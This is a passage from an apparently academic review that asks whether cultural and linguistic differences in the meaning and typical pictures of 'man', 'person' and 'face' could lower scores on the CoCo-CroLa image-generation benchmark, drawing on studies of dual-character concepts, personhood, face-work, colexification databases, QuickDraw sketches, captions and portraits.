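Karklina (2022), writing about human dignity in international law, quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's remark that the idea of essential contestedness "has run wild". Karklina thinks people are tempted to call a vague concept essentially contested because doing so relieves the pressure to define it. The label is similarly tempting to anyone explaining a benchmark's limits, since calling "man" contested is much easier than working out which disagreement about men would change a picture.

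### Men and "real men"

A more recent theory fits "man" better because it doesn't require anyone to disagree. In 2013 Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman proposed that some concepts have a dual character, meaning that people have two criteria for deciding what counts as an example. One criterion for being a scientist is running experiments and analysing data, and the other is being committed to finding things out. In one of their stories, a character named George runs experiments for a company but has no interest in the answers, so he meets only the first criterion.

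Participants who read stories of this type gave average ratings just above the midpoint to two statements that seem to conflict: that there is a sense in which the person is a scientist, and that he is ultimately not truly a scientist. But they simply considered a pharmacist who had no interest in medicine to be a pharmacist.

Leslie's analysis of "man" applies this theory to gender. Guo, Dweck and Markman (2021) tested this analysis in *Gender Categories as Dual-Character Concepts?*, using English and participants recruited online. "Man" passed the tests based on wording alone. Participants thought "a true man" sounded about as natural as phrases like "a true artist". They also found it fairly natural to say that someone is clearly a man in one sense but not truly a man in another.

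The result changed when participants read about a particular man, John, a father of two who cries over small things, earns nothing, submits to his wife and never stands up for his family. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the statement that John is in a sense clearly a man four points higher than the statement that he is not truly a man. Conservatives and liberals answered alike. To check whether participants were hiding their real views, Guo and colleagues asked another group how society would judge John, and got the same pattern.

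They then asked people what would make someone not a true man. Moral failings such as abuse or infidelity came up in 47 percent of the answers, and breaches of stereotypical gender norms in only 14 percent. In a final experiment, participants leaned towards agreeing that a man who had done something like abusing his children was not truly a man, with an average rating of 4.76, where 4 was the midpoint. The average rating for women who had done the same things was 2.98.

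The participants associated "man" with an ideal that was mostly about decency. A photograph cannot show whether a man is honest or faithful to his partner. Toughness is easier to photograph, but participants did not think a man who lacked it was any less a man.

Phillips and Plunkett (2023), in *Are there really any dual-character concepts?*, doubt that such concepts exist. In three studies, they found that words like "pharmacist" can produce the dual pattern in a suitable story and that words like "scientist" often fail to. Changing the conversation around a statement can also change the result, even with the original stories. They suspect that people are using these words flexibly, as they do words in general. If so, the ideal is even less likely to affect a benchmark, because the short prompts give almost no context to bring it out.

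Tests in other languages seem to be rare. Keiser's *Dual Character Concept Terms* offers evidence from grammar instead. In Spanish, "Tom es profesor" and "Tom es un profesor" both mean that Tom is a teacher, but a speaker who wants to call him a *real* teacher has to include the article "un". Similarly, "Ramona es portera" means that Ramona works as a doorkeeper, while "Ramona es una portera" can be an insult meaning that she gossips. French has a similar contrast.

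Keiser's evidence suggests that the two readings exist outside English, but it consists of constructed examples, mostly names of occupations, not experiments with speakers. The contrast also requires the verb "to be", which the Spanish for "a photograph of ___" does not contain.

Researchers repeating the experiments elsewhere would have to translate "true" as well as "man". *The ambiguity of "true" in English, German, and Chinese* describes mixed evidence on whether such abstract concepts vary across cultures. Some studies found that people outside the West think quite differently about reference or free will, while others found little variation in many philosophical concepts.

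The idea that men can lose their manhood seems to be widespread. Bosson (2022) reports that people around the world recognise it, and describes a questionnaire that includes the claim that a man can fairly easily lose his status as a man. If most communities share that idea, their words for "man" must differ mainly in the ideals a man has to meet.

### Ideals of manhood that a photograph could show

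English "man" is ambiguous in another way, since it can mean a male adult or a human being. German uses "Mann" for a male adult and "Mensch" for a human being, while some languages use one word for both "man" and "person". An image generator that treated "man" as "human being" could correctly draw a woman, though few English speakers today would accept a woman for "a photograph of a man". A translator can usually resolve this difference in which people the word covers.

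Ideals of manhood are harder to translate into images. The anthropologist David Gilmore compared many societies in *Manhood in the Making* (1990) and concluded that most expect men to father children, provide for their dependants and protect them. He also described exceptions, including Tahitians and the Semai of Malaysia, who put little pressure on men to prove themselves. A portrait doesn't show whether a man has children or supports them. The expectation that men protect others might be visible if it leads people to picture someone large and muscular.

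The clearest examples are ideals that involve a particular look. In *Theorising Chinese Masculinity* (2002), Kam Louie describes two traditional Chinese ideals, *wen*, or cultural accomplishment, and *wu*, or martial strength. An illustrator might draw a man who embodies *wen* as slender and dressed in a scholar's robe, and one who embodies *wu* as a broad-shouldered soldier. If Chinese speakers gave more weight to *wen* than English speakers give to any scholarly ideal, they might picture the typical man as less muscular.

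Disputes about manhood in China have also concerned how men look in pictures. In 2021, when many viewers admired male stars with delicate features and make-up, the Chinese broadcasting regulator told television companies to stop showing men it considered effeminate. An official and a fan could disagree about which of two photographs shows an attractive or proper man.

However, both of them speak Chinese. The dispute shows that ideals can change what people want to see, but it doesn't show that Chinese speakers as a whole expect different pictures than English speakers do. English speakers also argue about soft and tough men, so to find out whether the two groups differ, someone would have to compare how common each preference is among speakers of each language.

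### Who counts as a person

Anthropologists have made larger claims about "person" than about "man". In a 1938 lecture, Mauss argued that the modern idea of the person has a history. He began with the Pueblo peoples and the peoples of the American Northwest, among whom a person was largely a role, with a name and a mask passed down through generations. He then discussed the Latin *persona*, which meant a mask and came to mean someone with legal rights. Moral philosophers and Christians added a conscience and a soul, and the person became a psychological being with an inner self only recently.

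Some historians reject Mauss's account of Rome. Mauss was tracing ideas about what a person essentially is, and he believed that people everywhere have had a sense of their own body and individuality. Even if his account is right, a Roman lawyer and a modern psychologist would have identified the same people in the street as persons, though they would have defined the word differently.

In the 1970s, Clifford Geertz called the Western conception of the person as a bounded, unique and integrated centre of awareness "a rather peculiar idea" among the world's cultures. He found that people in Java thought of a person in terms of inner feeling and outward conduct, and tried to refine both. In Bali, names and titles presented people as occupants of lasting roles. In Morocco, people identified one another by origin, trade or family, and chose whichever label suited the situation.

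Melford Spiro replied in 1993 that Geertz had confused a culture's public ideas about persons with how its members think of themselves. Spiro had worked in Burma, where Buddhists are taught that there is no lasting self, but the villagers he knew believed in one. On this view, Geertz had described public symbols and conventions, from which we might learn little about anyone's private idea of a person.

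This objection is serious for psychology but matters less for pictures, because photographs also follow public conventions. If Balinese convention treats a person mainly as the holder of a role, Balinese speakers might expect a picture of a person to show clothes that mark the role, whatever they privately believe about the self. This is only a possibility, because Geertz did not study what pictures people expected.

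Another debate concerns whether people have to earn personhood. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in 1984 that they do in traditional African thought. In his account, a newborn is human but not yet fully a person. People become persons by taking part in the community and meeting its obligations, so an elder is more of a person than a child, and an adult can fail to become a person. As evidence, Menkiti noted that funerals are often brief for small children and elaborate for the old.

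The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye replied that a human being is a person at any age and of any social rank. He thought people earn status and a good character, but not personhood. Gyekye acknowledged that speakers of Akan, a Ghanaian language, say that a cruel or selfish man "is not a person". But he took this as a judgement of the man's conduct, and held that the man still had the same rights as anyone else.

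The Akan expression resembles the English expression "not a real man", and similar expressions exist in languages that Saxon and Wang tested. Hebrew speakers tell someone who is behaving badly to be a "ben adam", which literally means a person. Geertz reported that Javanese people described small children, boors and the flagrantly immoral as "not yet Javanese", meaning not yet fully human. *Does Humanness Matter?* argues that humanness is itself a dual character concept, whose descriptive side, but not its normative side, includes our tendency to planned violence.

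Hardly any of these differences would be visible in a photograph. The cruel man who "is not a person" in Akan looks like any other man. Someone who agreed with Gyekye and someone who agreed with Menkiti could accept the same ten pictures. Age is the one likely exception. If elders are the fullest persons, people might picture someone older when they hear the word, and would be less likely to picture a baby. But English speakers probably don't picture a baby for "person" either, although they have no doubt that babies are persons.

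Whether people associate "person" more with men than with women matters for pictures. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* compared the contexts in which words appear online. In one study, 538 words for traits that commonly describe people, such as "extroverted", appeared in contexts more like those of words for men than those of words for women. The difference was modest but reliable. A reader or an image generator that learned this pattern might picture a man for "person" more often than a woman, and the strength of the pattern could vary between languages even if everyone agreed on what "person" means.

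### The social sense of "face"

Of the three words, "face" has the best-known difference in meaning. In "The Chinese Concepts of 'Face'" (1944), the anthropologist Hsien Chin Hu explained that Chinese speakers distinguish two kinds of face. *Mianzi* is prestige that comes from success and display, and people can borrow it, add to it or struggle for it. *Lian* is the respect that a group has for someone of good moral character. A person who loses *lian* loses the confidence of the community and can hardly function in it. The psychologist David Ho objected in 1976 that speakers sometimes use the two terms interchangeably.

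The sociologist Erving Goffman turned the idea of face into a general theory in "On Face-Work" (1955). He defined face as the positive social value that people claim for themselves in an encounter through how they act and how others interpret it, so it depends on other people's cooperation. Goffman placed face in this sense in the flow of events between people, not in or on the body.

The social sense of the Chinese word *lian* seems to matter little for an image benchmark, because *lian* is also the ordinary word for the front of the head. A Chinese speaker who wants a photograph of one wants eyes, a nose and a mouth. English speakers use the social sense too, when they talk of losing face. An image generator might confuse the two senses, as it might draw a financial bank instead of a river bank, but this would be a mistake in both languages.

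The survey Saxon and Wang cite for "face" doesn't support their case either, because people who disagree about what a computer should infer from a face can still agree on what a face looks like.

### Objections to depicting faces

Rules against depicting faces, by contrast, directly concern which pictures people will accept. In Islam, these rules come mainly from hadith, reports of what Muhammad said and did. Some hadith warn that God will order the makers of images to bring their creations to life and punish them when they fail.

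Muslim jurists have never agreed on which images are forbidden. Many classical jurists forbade all pictures of living beings, while others, especially in the Maliki school, objected mainly to sculptures that cast a shadow. Some held that a figure without a head does not count as an image of a living being, which is one reason some Muslims today prefer faceless dolls and illustrations. Persian and Ottoman artists painted many faces, including Muhammad's, though some later painters covered his with a veil.

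Scholars also disagreed about photography. In the early twentieth century the Egyptian mufti Muhammad Bakhit al-Muti'i permitted it, arguing that a camera captures a reflection and does not create a likeness. The Saudi scholar Abd al-Aziz ibn Baz later rejected that argument and allowed photographs of people only where necessary, as on identity documents. In 2024 the Taliban adopted a law banning the publication of images of living beings in Afghanistan. But most Muslims see printed faces every day. In Indonesia, which has one of the largest Muslim populations of any country, faces appear on banknotes, identity cards and election posters.

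Jewish and Christian traditions contain similar disagreements, many about the biblical commandment against graven images. In the Birds' Head Haggadah, a Passover book made in Germany around 1300, most of the Jewish figures have birds' heads, and scholars still debate why. Other medieval Jewish manuscripts show human faces. Many members of the Amish, a Christian group in North America, refuse to pose for photographs, but some communities are less strict about it.

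Other rules concern whose face may appear. Some ultra-Orthodox Jewish newspapers do not print pictures of women. In 2015 one of them, the Israeli paper *HaMevaser*, removed Angela Merkel from a photograph of world leaders marching in Paris. Many other Jews found this absurd. In some Aboriginal communities in Australia, people avoid pictures of those who have died. That custom matters a great deal to a newspaper or museum, but it would not affect a generator's picture of an imaginary person.

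Objections of this kind can change the expected picture. Someone who holds them might want a figure with a blank face, a person seen from behind or no picture at all. The cross-consistency score cannot count the absence of a picture as a success, because it requires pictures to compare.

But the objections follow religion and local custom, which vary among speakers of the same language. The Amish speak English and a dialect of German. *HaMevaser* is published in Hebrew, as are many newspapers that print women's faces. The effect of a rule against depiction on a language's score would therefore depend on how many of its speakers accept the rule.

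The formula from the worked example gives a rough estimate of the loss. Suppose English speakers always expect a visible face, a tenth of another community wants only faceless figures, and the similarities are 0.8 and 0.5 as before. A generator that matched this mix would lose 0.3 × 1 × 0.1, or 0.03, on "face". If the whole community wanted faceless figures, the generator would lose 0.3. None of the seven languages in CoCo-CroLa comes close to that.

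### How ideals could change what seems typical

The main objection to Saxon and Wang's argument is that people can disagree about a concept for centuries and still accept the same photographs of the things it covers. The debates about personhood and social face are mostly of this kind. Ideals of manhood and rules against depiction can change what a picture shows, but much of the disagreement about them is between members of the same community.

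Norms can affect how people picture a category without affecting who they think belongs to it. An English speaker may have no doubt that a thin, timid man is a man and still picture someone else when asked to imagine a man. Guo and colleagues cite 1985 work by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, which showed that people's judgements about a category depend on how close an example comes to its ideals as well as to its average. Bear and Knobe's finding about grandmothers is consistent with this.

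In their experiments on "man", Guo and colleagues asked participants how seriously various traits and acts violated their ideal of a man. On a seven-point scale, the worst moral failings averaged 5.94 and the worst breaches of gender norms about 4.4. Participants thus seem to have kept some traditional norms in their ideal, even though they did not think that a man who broke them stopped being a man. If ideals influence what people picture, those norms could too.

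Norms also affect which photographs exist. People decide whom to photograph, which pictures to publish and how to caption them, and they tend to choose pictures they consider fit to show. An editor who removes women from photographs, or a regulator who bans delicate-looking men from television, changes what everyone else sees. People may come to expect what they usually see, and an image generator trained on the published pictures will learn the same pattern.

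This reply supports part of the claim by explaining how a norm could change the expected picture of a man even when speakers of a language aren't confused about the word. But the studies of ideals and typicality did not compare languages, so they can't show that ideals differ enough between languages to matter. The reply also applies only to ideals that involve a visible appearance, so it helps with "man" much more than with "person".

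Any effect might also be hard to detect. Suppose English speakers expect one kind of picture of a man 80 percent of the time, while different ideals lead speakers of another language to expect it 70 percent of the time. With the same similarities as before, a generator that met the second group's expectations would score 0.018 lower (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.1). That is about a sixth of the change in Stable Diffusion 1.4's score when the audit replaced one Japanese word for "woman" with another.

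## Comparisons of words, drawings and photographs across cultures

The estimates of the ceiling so far use invented proportions, because philosophers and anthropologists rarely count how many people picture each thing. Linguists and psychologists have counted more, comparing word lists from thousands of languages, billions of drawings, and the photographs that people take, choose and describe. The studies of words are most relevant to Saxon and Wang's claims about meaning, and the studies of drawings and photographs are closer to what a benchmark scores. Hardly any study covers both the meaning of a word and how people picture it, and much of the best data on pictures is about things like pizza and fish rather than faces or people.

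### One word for "man" and "person"

A language colexifies two meanings if its speakers use the same word for both. *Advancing the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications with New Workflows and Data* (Tjuka, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples. Vietnamese "xanh" has one broad meaning that covers blue and green. German "böse" has two related meanings, angry and evil. English "ear" is two words that only happen to sound alike, one for a part of the body and one for a part of a grain plant. Linguists call all three cases colexification because they often can't tell them apart in languages whose history is little known.

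Whether a word has one broad meaning or two separate senses can affect which pictures people accept for it. Someone whose language has a single word for hand and arm may accept a picture of either, while someone using a word with two senses usually wants a picture of one of them.

Tjuka and colleagues built the fourth version of CLICS, a database of colexifications with words from 2,150 languages in 249 families. For each word list, a program records every pair of meanings that share a form. In *CLICS⁴ as CLLD Web Application*, Tjuka, Forkel and List (2026) present the website that followed in April 2026 and say they will not update it further in its current form.

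The counts for "man" in the table come from *Concept MALE PERSON* in the fourth version of CLICS. The counts for "person" and "face" come from *Concept PERSON* and *Concept FACE* in the third version.

| Pair of meanings | Words that express both | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Man and husband | 224 | 4 |
| Man and person | 217 | 4 |
| Man and boy | 23 | 4 |
| Person and man | 205 | 3 |
| Person and woman | 3 | 3 |
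| Face and eye | 38 | 3 |
| Face and forehead | 21 | 3 |
| Face and cheek | 19 | 3 |
| Face and mouth | 13 | 3 |
| Face and nose | 4 | 3 |

These are counts, not rates. Snee and List (2026) explain in *Computing Detailed Colexifications with Missing Data Information from the CLICS⁴ Collection* that many word lists are short, so a pair may be missing because nobody collected one of the words. The average meaning in CLICS⁴ has words from only 607 languages. The 217 words for both "man" and "person" would be about 10 percent of all the languages, or 36 percent if both meanings had only average coverage. The true rate is probably nearer the lower figure, since most basic word lists include "man" and "person".

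The number of language families is more informative than the number of words, because related languages inherit words from a common ancestor. Welsh "dyn", Cornish "den" and Breton "den" all mean both "man" and "person", but they come from the same older word. The third version of the database, described in *The Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications, reproducible analysis of cross-linguistic polysemies* (Rzymski and Tresoldi, 2019), lists a single word for "man" and "person" in 199 languages from 41 families. For comparison, a single word for "hand" and "arm", the standard example of a difference in coverage, occurs in 48 families. Speakers in many parts of the world must therefore have arrived independently at a single word for "man" and "person".

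CLICS lists Spanish "hombre", Indonesian "orang", French "homme" and Hindi "aadmi" under both "man" and "person". Of these four languages, Spanish and Indonesian are among the seven in CoCo-CroLa. But Spanish speakers use "hombre" for humans in general mainly in phrases like "prehistoric man", and they also have "persona". Indonesian "orang" ordinarily means a person, and speakers can specify a man with "pria" or "laki-laki". A translator can keep the two meanings apart in all seven languages, so the overlap should not affect the benchmark as it stands.

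It could affect an extension to other languages. If a language had only one ordinary word for both meanings, the entries for "man" and "person" would produce the same prompt. Suppose its speakers expect three men for every woman when they read that prompt, while English speakers expect only men for "man" and as many women as men for "person". With the similarities from the worked example, a generator that met local expectations would lose 0.3 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.075 on "man" and nothing on "person".

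The overlap with "husband" should matter less, because context usually makes the meaning clear. German "Mann" means husband in "mein Mann" (my husband) and man in most other phrases. CLICS also lists the Beijing form of "nanren" under both meanings. Readers of either language are unlikely to take "a photograph of a man" to mean a photograph of a husband.

In the table, "person" and "man" share 205 words, while "person" and "woman" share three. In many unrelated languages, people have treated men as the default kind of person, or a word for people in general has narrowed to mean men. This fits the earlier finding that "person" appears online in contexts more like those of words for men than words for women. However, vocabulary changes slowly, and a shared word doesn't prove that speakers today picture a man.

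### Words for the face and its parts

Words for "face" overlap with other meanings much less often. In Hawaiian, "maka" can mean an eye or a face, and CLICS lists the same overlap for Maori "mata" and Bemba "insó". It also lists Irish "éadan" as meaning a forehead or a face. In the third version of the database, the body part that most often shares a word with "face" is "eye". The two share 38 words, less than a fifth of the number shared by "person" and "man".

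Tjuka, Forkel and List (2024), in *Universal and cultural factors shape body part vocabularies*, show that this overlap is part of a general pattern. They found 110 pairs of body parts that share a name across 1,028 language varieties. People often use one word for neighbouring parts, such as the chin and jaw, or for a part and the whole that contains it, such as the forehead and face. Beyond that, languages differ in whether they group parts by shape or by function.

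A generator that drew a close-up of an eye for "maka" would get a low cross-consistency score even though the picture was correct, because the close-up would look very different from a face. But Spanish "cara", German "Gesicht", Chinese "lian" and Japanese "kao" all refer to the same region of the head as English "face", and so do the ordinary Hebrew and Indonesian words. Of Saxon and Wang's three examples, "face" seems to vary least in its boundaries among the languages they tested.

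Like the BabelNet check, colexification shows only differences in which meanings a word covers. Two languages with separate words for "man" and "person" look identical in the database, even if their speakers picture a typical man differently.

### Words in context

Researchers can detect subtler differences from how people use words in running text. Thompson and colleagues used word embeddings, which are similar for words that appear in similar contexts. For each meaning, they found its neighbouring words in one language and checked whether the translations of those words were equally close in another. If the word for "man" were close to words for soldiers and work in one language, and to words for fathers and the home in another, the two words would align poorly.

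Thompson and colleagues compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages this way. Words for numbers, quantities and relatives aligned best, while words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts aligned much less well. Languages also aligned better when their speakers had more similar cultures, lived closer together or shared more history.

This is good evidence that translation equivalents differ in meaning, at least if meaning is a matter of use, but weaker evidence about pictures. Words for relatives align well because their meanings depend on one another. A father is a male parent, and everyone who has a word for him also needs words for mothers and children. A Hebrew speaker and an Indonesian speaker could agree on how these words are related and still picture fathers of different ages in different clothes.

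Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, used Wikipedia articles in 35 languages and found that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones. This is encouraging for a benchmark of nouns for tangible things. It also suggests that the ideals attached to "man" differ more between languages than the body the word refers to, which a camera can record.

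Essays by 38,500 people with those native languages who were taking the Test of English as a Foreign Language showed variation of the same general kind. Everyone wrote in English, so the words were the same. The writers may have carried over habits from their first language, or they may have had different experiences to write about. People can therefore differ in how they use a word even when they are all using the same one.

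Text also leaves out much of what people picture, especially the details that everyone in a community takes for granted. People seldom write that a banana is yellow or that a man has two arms, because their readers already know it. If most people in a community picture a man in a particular kind of shirt, they have little reason to mention the shirt. Two words can therefore appear near almost the same words in text even when their speakers picture different things.

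### Meanings that every language may share

The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard are much more optimistic about shared meaning. They argue that every language has words or fixed expressions for about 65 basic meanings that can't be defined in simpler terms. These include SOMEONE, PEOPLE and BODY. They treat English "person", in a phrase like "this person", as another way to express SOMEONE. They don't count "men" and "women" as basic, but they think most or perhaps all languages have words for these meanings, which they define using simpler ones.

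A fair number of languages have one word for "man" and "person". This is compatible with the theory because Wierzbicka and Goddard allow a word to have several senses, as long as one of them matches the basic meaning and speakers can tell it apart from the others. Critics complain that this makes the theory hard to refute, since a linguist who fails to find a separate word for a meaning can always propose a second sense of an existing one. The evidence for the theory also comes from detailed studies of only a few dozen of the several thousand languages that people speak.

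The theory is also compatible with the findings of Thompson and colleagues, because two words can share a core meaning even when people use them in different contexts. An English speaker and a Japanese speaker might understand "someone" in exactly the same way and still talk about different people.

If Wierzbicka and Goddard are right, the most basic sense of "person" is shared across cultures. The word could still cause problems in an image benchmark, because the simplest and most widely shared meanings leave the most visual details for the image generator to supply.

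### 2.6 billion drawings

QuickDraw is an online Google game in which players have 20 seconds to sketch a given thing while a neural network tries to guess it. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.6 billion QuickDraw sketches of 344 concepts, made between 2016 and 2019 by players in 236 countries and territories.

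Pera and colleagues estimated how many ways people draw each concept by embedding each sketch with the image model DINOv2 and grouping sketches with similar embeddings. The median concept had two groups. Nearly everyone draws a donut the same way, but some people draw pizza as a slice and others as a whole pie. Drawings of phones range from landlines to several kinds of smartphone. Some of the differences are trivial. For example, one group of fish sketches faces left and the other faces right.

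This is the closest anyone has come to measuring expected pictures, which include proportions as well as kinds, on a large scale. For each group of sketches, Pera and colleagues calculated how strongly a country favours it. Suppose 60 percent of one country's pizzas are slices, compared with 30 percent everywhere else. The odds of a slice are 60 to 40 in that country and 30 to 70 elsewhere, so the ratio between them is (60 / 40) ÷ (30 / 70), or 3.5. A ratio of 1 would mean the country draws slices as often as others do. The two percentages correspond to *q* and *p* in the formula for the benchmark's loss, so data like these could replace the invented numbers.

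Countries with similar ratios formed recognisable groups, such as Latin America, the post-Soviet countries, and Africa with the Middle East. The English-speaking countries also grouped together, although they are geographically far apart. Latin America was separate from Europe, which is another reason to doubt that Spanish should have a single column.

#### Sketches compared with words

Pera and colleagues also compared the sketches with word embeddings. For each concept, they ranked all the others by how similar their sketches were and again by how similar their words were. The two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.098. This is weaker evidence about culture than it might seem, because the rankings would differ even if everyone drew each concept the same way. For example, a slice of pizza looks like a triangle, but people rarely write about pizza and triangles together.

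Their comparison with cultural distance is more relevant. They used a measure of how much countries differ in values and behaviour, based on the World Values Survey, to test whether sketches or words better reflected those differences. The sketches matched the survey measure 32 percent better than the words did, but the size of this advantage depends heavily on how many countries the comparison starts from.

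| Most represented countries | Advantage of sketches, latest survey only | Advantage of sketches, all survey years |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.4% | 3% |
| 50 | 3.8% | 17% |
| 100 | 32% | 45% |

The survey does not cover every country, so the 32 percent figure comes from 51 countries. Pera and colleagues also tested whether sketches and words were each related to culture after controlling for the other. With 25 or 100 countries, only sketches were related to culture, but with 50 countries both were, and the relation was slightly stronger for words.

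The comparison was also somewhat unfair to words. Pera and colleagues gave each country the embeddings of its main language, so Australia and the United States had identical word embeddings but could have different sketches. The embeddings came from a multilingual model, and such models generally learn to give a word and its translation similar embeddings, which hides some of the differences between them. The result supports the view that drawings contain cultural information that translated words lack, but I would not rely much on the figure of 32 percent.

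#### What the drawings can show about faces

Google's public list of QuickDraw concepts includes "face" but not "person" or "man". Pera and colleagues do not report a separate result for "face". Google has published a sample of 50 million sketches with the players' countries, so anyone could check whether, for example, Japanese and American players draw different mixes of faces.

In 2007 Masaki Yuki, William Maddux and Takahiko Masuda found that Japanese participants relied more on the eyes, and Americans more on the mouth, when they judged the emotion in a face. Popular Japanese emoticons like ^_^ also show mood through the eyes, while Western ones like :) show it through the mouth. The features that QuickDraw players emphasise in a sketch might differ in the same way. But half of the QuickDraw sketches took less than ten seconds, and a face drawn that fast is likely to be an outline with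 a few features. It would reveal little about the age, skin or expression that people expect in a photograph.

The sample has other limits. Players in the United States made 41.3 percent of the sketches, compared with 1.53 percent for Japan and 0.23 percent for Israel. The main analysis covered only the 100 most represented countries, which do not include mainland China. Even 0.23 percent is about six million sketches, or some 17,000 for each concept, so the problem is who the players are rather than how many sketches they made. Their age and education are unknown, and Pera and colleagues inferred their location from IP addresses, so a Japanese speaker in California counts as American.

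The dataset also contains only sketches that the neural network recognised. The network learned from earlier players, many of them American. It would have been less likely to recognise an unfamiliar local version of something, so more of those sketches would be missing. This resembles the flaw in a benchmark that uses English pictures as its standard, and it probably makes the world's drawings look more alike than they are.

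### What people mention in a photograph

Other researchers compare the words people use to describe the same picture. In *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) used about 3,600 photographs from around the world, captioned by speakers of many languages. They translated all the English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean captions into English with GPT-4, then used a program to list the objects, attributes and relations in each.

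Captions in three languages mentioned 46.0 percent more objects between them than captions in a single language, and 66.1 percent more relations, such as one thing being on top of another. Captions in any two languages shared, on average, 63.1 percent of their objects and 39.5 percent of their relations. Some of that mismatch would also appear between two groups of English speakers. But all the captioners could read English and had seen the same sample caption first, which probably made their captions more alike.

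The Japanese captions mentioned more relations than the English ones (1.99 per picture against 1.54), which fits earlier psychologists' reports that Americans concentrate on the main object in a scene and Japanese people on how things relate. But the Japanese captions also mentioned more objects (3.41 against 2.59) and almost twice as many attributes. The Korean captions were close to the English ones on all three counts, so the differences do not simply divide East from West.

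In *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, Uri Berger and Edoardo Ponti (2025) extended the comparison to 31 languages and looked at when people mention something visible in a picture. Speakers of all the languages tended to mention people and animals. They seldom mentioned clothing accessories, and they differed most in whether they mentioned landscape features. Japanese captions referred to clothing far more often than English ones. Speakers of neighbouring or related languages tended to mention the same things.

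"Face", "person" and "man" belong to a category that people everywhere notice. That counts against a deep difference in how they see a person, but it doesn't show which person they would picture from the word alone, because captioners choose words for a photograph they already have. A user of an image generator has to imagine the photograph from a word.

The details captioners omit can be a better guide to their expectations than the details they include. In 2016 Emiel van Miltenburg examined English captions of photographs of babies and found that people often mentioned that a baby was black or Asian but rarely that one was white. They apparently treated a white baby as the ordinary case. If captioners in Japan or Indonesia left a different group unmentioned, that would be evidence that people there expect different pictures for the same noun. Researchers could look for this in existing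 captions, as long as they also counted how often each group appeared in the photographs.

Differences in captions can also affect image generators through their training data. Ye and colleagues trained captioning models on one language at a time and found that each did best on captions from its own language. A model trained on translated Japanese captions scored 0.27 on a standard measure against other Japanese captions and 0.23 against English ones. Image generators make pictures from text instead of text from pictures, but they could learn similar patterns. If Japanese captioners mention clothes more often, for instance, a Japanese prompt that doesn't mention clothes may correspond to different training pictures than an English prompt that doesn't mention them.

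### How much of a portrait the face fills

Research on portraits provides the clearest evidence that communities prefer different pictures of a person. In *Culture and Aesthetic Preference* (2008), Takahiko Masuda, Richard Gonzalez, Letty Kwan and Richard Nisbett measured portraits in museum collections and found that the face filled a much larger share of the picture in Western works than in East Asian ones. East Asian artists showed more of the body and the surroundings.

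Museum portraits are weak evidence about the present because artists followed the conventions of their time and materials. A tall hanging scroll, for example, suits a full-length figure better than a small canvas does. Masuda and colleagues also asked American and East Asian students to take portrait photographs of a model. The Americans tended to fill more of the frame with the model, leaving less room for the background than the East Asian students did. People's preferences among portrait photographs differed in the same direction.

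Chih-Mao Huang and Denise Park found a similar difference in 2013 in Facebook profile photographs, which people choose outside an experiment. American users favoured close-ups of the face and had more intense facial expressions, while users in Taiwan and other East Asian places included more background.

These studies measure which pictures people want more directly than comparisons of words can, and they use pictures of people, while most of the drawings show other things. But the participants knew they were making or choosing a portrait. Someone who prefers a full-length portrait may still accept a close-up as a photograph of a person, and may even expect an image generator to produce one. The studies also compared broad regions, so they can't distinguish between Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers, and they provide little evidence about Hebrew and Indonesian speakers.

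Framing could still lower a benchmark score, because image models represent close-ups and full-length pictures differently. Suppose English speakers expect a close-up 80 percent of the time for any noun for a person, and Japanese speakers 50 percent of the time. With the same similarities as before, a generator that matched the Japanese expectation would lose 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.054, on each of these nouns. Across the 32 nouns for people, that would lower its average on the full list by about 0.009.

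Such a loss would have nothing to do with the meaning of "person" or "man". Researchers could test for it by adding "close-up" or "full-length" to the prompt in both languages. If the gap for "person" disappeared, the cause would be how the images are usually composed. Saxon and Wang's explanation would then be wrong for that word, although their warning about the score would still be right.

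## Surveys and ratings of what people expect and accept

Drawings and portraits show what people make or choose, so researchers must infer what people expect. Surveys and ratings are more direct because participants answer a question. But the question is usually whether something is acceptable, and people can accept a picture they would never have expected.

### The survey cited for "face"

Saxon and Wang's source for "face", *What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces* (Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues, 2022), is about software that judges people by their portraits. The researchers surveyed 3,745 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Half read about a company that analyses social media users' portraits to choose which product advertisements to show them, and the other half read about one that analyses job applicants' portraits to help decide whom to hire.

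Participants then rated how far they agreed that eight such judgements were acceptable, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Some saw "fair", "reasonable" or another adjective instead of "acceptable", but the change in wording made no significant difference. The averages in the table come from the *Appendix* by Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues (2022).

| What the software judges | Advertising | Hiring |
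|---|---|---|
| Whether the person wears glasses | 2.03 | 3.16 |
| Gender | 2.66 | 3.82 |
| Skin colour | 2.88 | 4.19 |
| Emotional expression | 2.97 | 3.62 |
| Assertiveness | 4.69 | 4.89 |
| Likability | 5.04 | 5.16 |
| Intelligence | 5.25 | 5.34 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.29 | 5.18 |

Participants rejected judgements of character for both advertising and hiring. They accepted judgements of visible features for advertising but were less sure about them for hiring. Engelmann and colleagues write that most people found judgements of gender, skin colour and emotion impermissible in hiring, but the average ratings are close to the midpoint of 4, and only the one for skin colour is on the side of disagreement.

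Participants also explained their ratings, and a language model sorted the 29,760 explanations by type. Of those who rejected a judgement of character, 72 percent in the advertising group and 75 percent in the hiring group said that software can't tell character from a face. Those who objected to judging skin colour in hiring mostly called it irrelevant or harmful.

None of these answers concerns what a picture of a face should look like. Engelmann and colleagues showed no portraits because a particular face might have influenced the ratings. They used the phrase "essentially contested concepts", but their example was what makes an inference reasonable. They did not compare countries or languages, and they left the role of culture to future research.

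The survey therefore supports the 2023 claim at most indirectly, by showing that people attach moral importance to how others interpret a face.

### The same questions in four countries

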